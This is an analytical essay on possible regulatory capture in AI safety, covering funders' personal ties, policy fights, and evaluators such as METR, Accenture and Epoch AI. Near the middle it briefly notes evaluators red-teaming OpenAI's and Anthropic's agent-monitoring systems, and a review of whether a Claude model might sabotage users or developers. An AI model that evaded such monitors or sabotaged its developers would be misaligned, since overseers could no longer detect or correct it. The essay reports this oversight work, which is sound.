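These cases show close ties at the top of the field, but they don't show that friends were held to a lower standard. Public grant lists can't show whether they were, because they leave out rejected applicants.

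Even complete application files might not show whether a funder favors friends, because so few applicants are strangers. People who move to Berkeley to work on AI safety often share offices, parties and a dating pool with the people who fund them. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants have a friend at the funder and 27 of them get grants, while 2 of the other 10 do. The success rates are 30% and 20%, but one more grant to a stranger would erase the gap. Banning grants to friends would exclude most of the field.

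Funders could more easily publish the share of their money that goes to organizations whose leaders have had close personal relationships with the funders' staff. Outsiders would then know how large the problem could be, although the figure wouldn't reveal favoritism either.

### From funder to lab

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. The post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* gives as one attraction that Carnegie's network was well outside his usual one. He returned to his usual network within a year. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and that the company had not announced the hire.

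Karnofsky works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections that must be in place as the company's models become more dangerous. He had earlier written about the principles behind such policies at Carnegie, according to his Berkman Klein Center biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. Besides his family ties to the company's leaders, he has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, which is a clear conflict of interest for someone working on rules about when the company should hold back.

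It is harder to show that these ties have affected his judgment. At Carnegie, Karnofsky promoted "if-then commitments", which require a company to stop if its model reaches a certain dangerous capability without certain protections in place. In an interview quoted by a commenter under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said, speaking only for himself, that no capability threshold would decide whether he paused. He would consider the protections in place, whether the AI seemed malicious, and whether a pause would lead other companies or governments to act. That leaves a company more freedom than a fixed threshold would. But he had married Daniela Amodei years before he wrote about if-then commitments, so we can't compare his views before and after contact with the Amodeis.

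Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led Open Philanthropy's research on the dangers of AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he wanted to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, partly because a leading lab can share evidence of danger from its own models, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

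He also gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies try to build superintelligence with current knowledge. One reader said the post was a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

People who want to halt AI development argue for working outside the labs, since the labs will resist any restraint. Carlsmith replied in the post that labs can also help bring restraint about, for example by supporting regulation, and that the world needs AI safety research in any case. Others worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, which encourages groupthink and makes its friends reluctant to criticize it. He agreed that this was a real drawback but accepted it. To protect his freedom to speak, he arranged in advance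 that he would need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, though he still expected some informal pressure.

Readers on LessWrong pressed Carlsmith hardest about shares. One asked why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe would accept shares that could lose much of their value if he did. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff less than other staff would push talented people toward making AI more capable, but paying them the same amount in cash would avoid that.

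Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the value of his shares hardly influenced him. He thought his social environment, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being an insider were much stronger sources of bias. These resemble the channels of cultural capture that James Kwak described.

Neither move looks much like a patent examiner doing favors for a future employer. Carlsmith mainly did research, and in the two years after Anthropic's founding, Open Philanthropy's public list showed no grant to the company. His post is a detailed, dated record of what he believed just before he joined, including that he would probably push harder than Anthropic for regulation. If he says something very different in a few years, and similar people outside the labs don't, that will be fairly good evidence of cognitive capture.

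### Grantees who criticize the labs

Luke Muehlhauser claimed that several Open Philanthropy grantees regularly criticized the leading labs. When some readers doubted this, he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. Muehlhauser himself sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

Of the list's 32 links, 29 led to posts on X from 18 accounts. The other three led to an essay about Anthropic's interpretability research, a scorecard of the labs' safety practices that several grantees had helped grade, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, defending lab employees' right to warn the public.

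A reader soon pointed out that two of the critics, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, wrote for Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser withdrew them. The reader also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman, of the Alignment Research Center, but Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would be willing to do so again. Removing Piper and Samuel left 27 posts from 16 accounts.

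Six of the 27 items on the list came from Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy later made its large grant to FAR.AI, so his criticism evidently didn't stop the funder from supporting FAR.AI. The grant is better evidence than the length of the list because it shows what happened to a critic afterward.

The list is less useful for checking whether grantees feel free to criticize Anthropic, which is where Oliver Habryka thought the risk lay, because many of the remaining posts are probably about OpenAI. About two-thirds of them date from the second half of May 2024 or the week after September 25, 2024. OpenAI was in the news both times, first over exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing it and then over its plans to restructure.

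Muehlhauser also called the list a convenience sample, so we can't use it to estimate how many grantees kept quiet. A better check would be to take a random sample of grantees, count their public criticisms of each lab, and record what happened to their next grants.

### When safety groups and labs want different things

Policy fights show more clearly whose interests the safety groups serve, because the groups and the labs both have to take public positions. The table covers four of these fights.

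| Proposal | Main supporters | Main opponents | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Center for AI Safety, Encode, Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Safety-testing firms if it passed; large labs if it failed |
| OpenAI's restructuring (2024–2025) | OpenAI and its investors | Encode, former OpenAI staff, Musk, Meta | OpenAI's investors and staff if it went ahead; rival labs if it didn't |
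| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Labs that already published safety plans |
| Slowdown proposals (2026) | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind; about 1,300 lab employees | President Trump; Senator Josh Hawley opposed an antitrust exemption | Leading labs, if a slowdown protects their position; evaluators |

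SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophes they could have prevented with reasonable care. Most of the large labs fought it while safety groups campaigned for it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the industry had captured those groups. One supporter, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, did have a commercial interest, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. When critics pointed out that a law requiring audits might help Gray Swan, he said he would give up his stake.

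Anthropic's part in SB 1047 comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to let the state punish companies mainly after a catastrophe rather than before one. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. The request shows intent, and the amendments suggest influence. The standard also requires showing that the changes were bad for the public, and people who trust lawsuits to deter carelessness would say they weren't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so it never became law.

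Safety groups also opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control. Encode supported Musk's attempt to stop it in court, and Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who now heads Guidelight, organized an open letter against it. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit stayed in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring that October, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

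Blocking OpenAI's restructuring would have helped Anthropic, Meta and Musk's own AI company, so this episode could also fit the theory that one lab uses safety groups against another. Proving that would require evidence that a rival asked for the campaign or paid for it with that aim. The episode may also let us test whether a funder influences the groups it supports. Some groups that fought the restructuring may now want grants from the resulting foundation, and we can check whether those that get money criticize OpenAI less afterward.

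### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature" in a post, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks had investments in AI startups, so he also had a conflict of interest.

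Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei, the chief executive, gave a longer reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. That law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

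The exemption is the best evidence both for and against capture. It shows that Anthropic tried to shape the law and had some success, which is the evidence of intent and influence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But the exemption spared startups, the opposite of what Sacks complained about. In Stigler's theory, an established company should want small rivals to bear the costs too.

Companies just above the threshold might have a better complaint. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 0.83% of that revenue on it. Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would spend 0.07%, and probably less, because it already published a safety policy.

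Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. Anthropic does profit from startups that build products on Claude, but it could still gain from rules that discouraged a startup from training a rival model.

The accusation has become more plausible since then, because Anthropic now wants much stronger rules. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as airplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Such tests would cost a small developer proportionally more than publishing a document does. The FAA model also raises a concern about capture, because the agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Sacks repeated his charge on the *All-In* podcast that August, according to Fortune's *David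 Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei by pointing out that he asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still asks for it now that Anthropic leads. But a company that is behind can also gain from rules that slow the leader.

Capture could also work by preventing regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments capture regulation. The arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it is against the national interest. Sacks's complaint about startups resembles the first argument. That doesn't make him captured, since some rules do stifle innovation. But someone who looks for capture only among supporters of regulation will miss much of it.

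### The slowdown and the antitrust suit

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Amodei acknowledged that rivals who discuss this might break antitrust law, and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day.

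Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, so subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but doesn't want it controlled by private agreements between companies.

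These are allegations, and public statements on one day are weak evidence for them. American antitrust law allows rivals to choose the same course independently, so the plaintiffs have to show an agreement. They may cite Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work, but he could equally have meant safety measures that OpenAI would take on its own.

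The critics also disagree about whether AI companies would gain from regulation. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation to profit from it. Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that, in his view, could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the rules' effect, Anthropic is a poor example of Stigler's theory.

Whether a slowdown would favor Anthropic depends on the details of the rules. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A speed limit would first slow whichever lab was closest to automating its own research. If that lab were Anthropic, rivals could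 catch up. A rule that held every lab to the same rate of improvement would instead preserve Anthropic's lead.

Safety groups don't simply repeat the labs' position either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the protesters outside Anthropic's offices want a halt or a ban, while Amodei proposes a speed limit. Guidelight and Encode are closer to him. Their position could come from capture, agreement or a guess about what Congress might pass.

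No law has come out of the slowdown proposals, so there is no policy shift to assess under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The lawsuit could still provide evidence on intent, which is usually the hardest part of their standard to meet. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the companies' internal messages from September, including any about how a slowdown would affect their competitors.

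## Evaluators with ties to the companies they assess

Evaluators publish their verdicts on AI companies and often disclose their ties to those companies, so outsiders can compare the verdicts with the ties without waiting for a lawsuit to reveal private messages. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that critics on both sides cite, has one of the longest public records.

### Who pays METR

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and became a separate organization in December 2023. METR says it runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. On its *Updates* page, METR reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

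METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs. It accepts access to the companies' models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text the companies charge for when people use their models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the labs' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR could buy at least some tokens with its $71 million, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records. It would therefore find a threat to withdraw that access much harder to resist than a threat to withdraw free tokens.

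The ban on employees' donations doesn't cover investors. METR lists funding from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and from grants recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. If they still own shares, some of METR's funding comes from people who would lose money if a report hurt the company.

Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. If the $71 million includes that grant, the grant makes up about 14% of the total.

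METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in each assessment. Gyges quotes one unflattering disclosure, in which METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it worked in Constellation, a research center that also hosts lab staff. METR doesn't seem to be hiding these ties, but disclosing them doesn't make it easier to publish a report that could hurt a friend.

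### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators standing access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

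METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

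Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges attacked that comparison in September, before Anthropic published the terms, arguing that bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR has no power over Anthropic and stays only as long as Anthropic lets it. Anthropic's decision to give up the veto answers part of this objection, because METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but METR still can't make Anthropic act on them.

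METR hasn't always claimed that much authority. It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and said that nobody should call them audits. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison this time.

Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company with thousands of employees. METR now lists 25 technical staff below its leadership, so Gyges's guess that only a tiny fraction of its employees work on evaluations looks too low, but METR is still far smaller than the companies it assesses. A larger staff also wouldn't stop evaluators from being friends with the people they assess. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. In AI safety, that rule could exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

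Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay them and protect their independence.

### Evaluators that companies pay or choose

The consulting firm Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

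This is a plainer conflict of interest than any of METR's. It also fails a condition that the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of twelve evaluators, published on the day of the announcement. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with frontier AI companies. Losing Anthropic would barely affect Accenture, whose annual revenue is around $70 billion, but that doesn't guarantee its independence. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000 were $52 million, less than 1% of its revenue, and it still approved Enron's misleading financial statements. The partners who handled Enron depended on its business far more than the firm did.

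OpenAI has its own embedded assessors, and in November it named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of them. In one of METR's assessments of OpenAI, a month earlier, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

More such appointments should follow soon. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

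The companies also choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would have the labs pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator paid from such a fund would no longer depend on a single lab, but it would still depend on the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum is the labs' own industry group.

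### What the evaluators' own standard leaves out

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard for independence called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. When Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to the standard, and he became more critical after reading it.

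Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes a 19-page document for ignoring most of what other professions have learned about conflicts of interest. The first gap he names is that its question about employment covers only evaluators who *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job there can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

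He gives three cases:

- One of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others. His recent job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, and OpenAI credits him on its safety report for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behavior on mental health.

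All three ties were public. Bak-Coleman found the job talks in the disclosures section of METR's report, Cunningham's move in his published notes, and Hewitt's consulting on his website. By disclosing the job talks, METR went beyond what the checklist required. The three cases show that the checklist is too narrow, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

The job talks are the most worrying of the three ties, given how patent examiners treated possible employers. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so one member who was discussing a job could have had a large influence. A former job is harder to interpret, since people who leave a company may hold a grudge against it.

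AEF-1 also doesn't bar a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor owned. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, OpenAI's new assessor, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He says the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A tie like this would tempt an evaluator to be too hard on OpenAI, which is the opposite of capture by the company under assessment. The Forum's September letter goes further than AEF-1 by saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator.

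Bak-Coleman illustrates his points about family, future access and donors with an invented example. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a critical report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company, so he writes a favorable one. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

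AEF-1 has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator would still report his sister's offer. But one who treats the checklist as complete could leave the offer out. METR is a real example of all three problems, though in milder form: its staff have friends at the labs, Anthropic can end its access, and some of its donors have invested in Anthropic.

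To address future access, the Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Its signatories include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that catastrophe is near; Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence much sooner than Narayanan does; and Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition. So the demand for stricter terms comes from well outside the circle of friends that Bak-Coleman mapped.

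Some people inside AI safety distrust evaluators for a different reason. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators consistently avoid mentioning extinction, even though many of their staff and funders worry about it. METR does say on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, which is close to the same warning in milder language.

### One risk report, two reviews

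METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the best public record of how an evaluator with ties to a company handles a disagreement with that company. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main reason was that the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company.

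The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose for the model becoming such a replacement within three months was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the danger in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

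Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

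METR also disputed the argument itself. It said AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. It also said Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other sciences without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished reviews on April 27, one of the report as it stood and a second that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The second review dropped only two criticisms, which Anthropic was expected to address by saying that one employee had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked employees to imagine. It kept the criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument, because no change of wording could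 fix them.

METR recommends that readers use the original review. In both versions, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the risk report.

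METR may have honestly used all the evidence it had, or it may have given a familiar company the benefit of the doubt by supplying the argument that the company had failed to make. We could tell which if METR reviewed an equally weak report from a lab where its staff had fewer friends. Because METR published both versions, we know it didn't quietly drop its criticisms between April 27 and publication on May 8, but we don't know what changed in the drafts before April 27.

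Anthropic also had a general right to veto this review. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. That made the veto harder to use, but METR still wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could block it.

### The missing evidence in November

METR had far more access for its next major report on Anthropic, but the report gave readers less to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyze data.

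They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

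For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. The categories it announced on October 15 are much narrower, so the report isn't a fair test of the new terms. But those categories include details of model architecture, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them, so the next report could also lose a lot of evidence.

Redactions had mattered much less in March, when METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In November, readers had to take METR's word for the evidence behind its main finding. The Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described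 METR as an "independent monitoring group". How far readers can trust a finding without seeing the evidence depends almost entirely on whether that description is right.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

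METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, a finding that a captured evaluator would be tempted to leave out. The estimate of Anthropic's speed is harder to classify. The company was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and rapid progress might have attracted investors as well as alarmed regulators.

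### OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch kept this secret because of a contract. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only after that announcement.

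TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

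On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. The page lists three FrontierMath contracts with OpenAI, as well as work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. But it gives dollar amounts only for donations, so readers can't calculate how much Epoch depends on the labs. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

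We would expect regulatory capture to produce a secrecy clause that protects the company paying for the work. But in April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, well below what OpenAI had announced. The two figures weren't fully comparable, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems. Even so, the result embarrassed a client, and we wouldn't expect a captured evaluator to publish it.

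### How many verdicts would be enough

Agreement with a company is weak evidence of capture when the company may well be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captured evaluator would accept a company's conclusion about risk 95% of the time and an independent one 80% of the time. Each agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in both of its reviews of automated R&D, which would raise an initial 20% probability of capture to about 26%. A single rejection would instead have a ratio of 0.05/0.20, which would lower the 20% to about 6%, and about eight agreements would be needed to offset it.

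This calculation leaves out METR's criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, which would be less likely if METR were captured. It also treats the reviews as independent, although many of the same people may work on them.

We would have better evidence of capture if METR excused faults at Anthropic that it condemned at OpenAI. METR has published only one pair of assessments similar enough to compare. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the comparable exercise at OpenAI in October, a team of two also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. This is a little evidence of equal treatment, though the team sizes and the systems differed.

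Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least twelve reviews or assessments of AI companies. Eight were about Anthropic alone, three were about OpenAI alone, and one covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. That is far too few for a statistical comparison of evaluators with and without ties. If evaluators without ties found a serious problem in 40% of their reviews and evaluators with ties found one in 20%, we would need around 80 reviews from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors would need more than six years to produce 160 reviews, even if each published one every quarter.

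Having two evaluators assess the same models would give an answer much sooner. Suppose that one has ties to the company and the other doesn't, and that they disagree about ten models. If each were equally likely to find the more serious problem, the chance that the one without ties would do so at least nine times is about 1%. That evaluator might just be stricter, so both should also assess a company to which neither has ties. If the gap disappears there, strictness can't explain the original result.

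## The 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" and reports of self-censorship

The third test, the treatment of dissent, is hard to apply to researchers because outsiders can't examine a paper that someone decided not to write. The best-documented case involves Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including AI. In December 2021 they published a critique of their own field, and Cremer wrote that senior colleagues had tried to stop them.

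### What Cremer and Kemp argued

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they traced mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder. They thought it rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people developing into enhanced or digital beings. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they think an extra happy person makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, for at least some choices, the effect on the distant future matters most.

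Together, these beliefs imply that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶), more than the number of people now alive. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could estimate such small probabilities well enough to rely on the answer. They suggested ignoring risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility.

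Cremer and Kemp also objected to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. They thought few people would agree. They noted that even among philosophers, only 23.6% in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

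"Democratising Risk" criticized the field's method of taking a short list of hazards and asking whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study climate and disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, how one failure sets off another, and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp were particularly worried about the response, because governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. They cited a paper in which Bostrom discusses worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that could destroy civilization.

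Cremer and Kemp also thought the field treated technological progress as almost unstoppable. In their view, it therefore favored "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, and seldom explained why this would be easier than a ban. That criticism has held up well. By 2026 a ban on superintelligence was one of the main positions in AI safety, though its supporters may have reached it without reading their paper.

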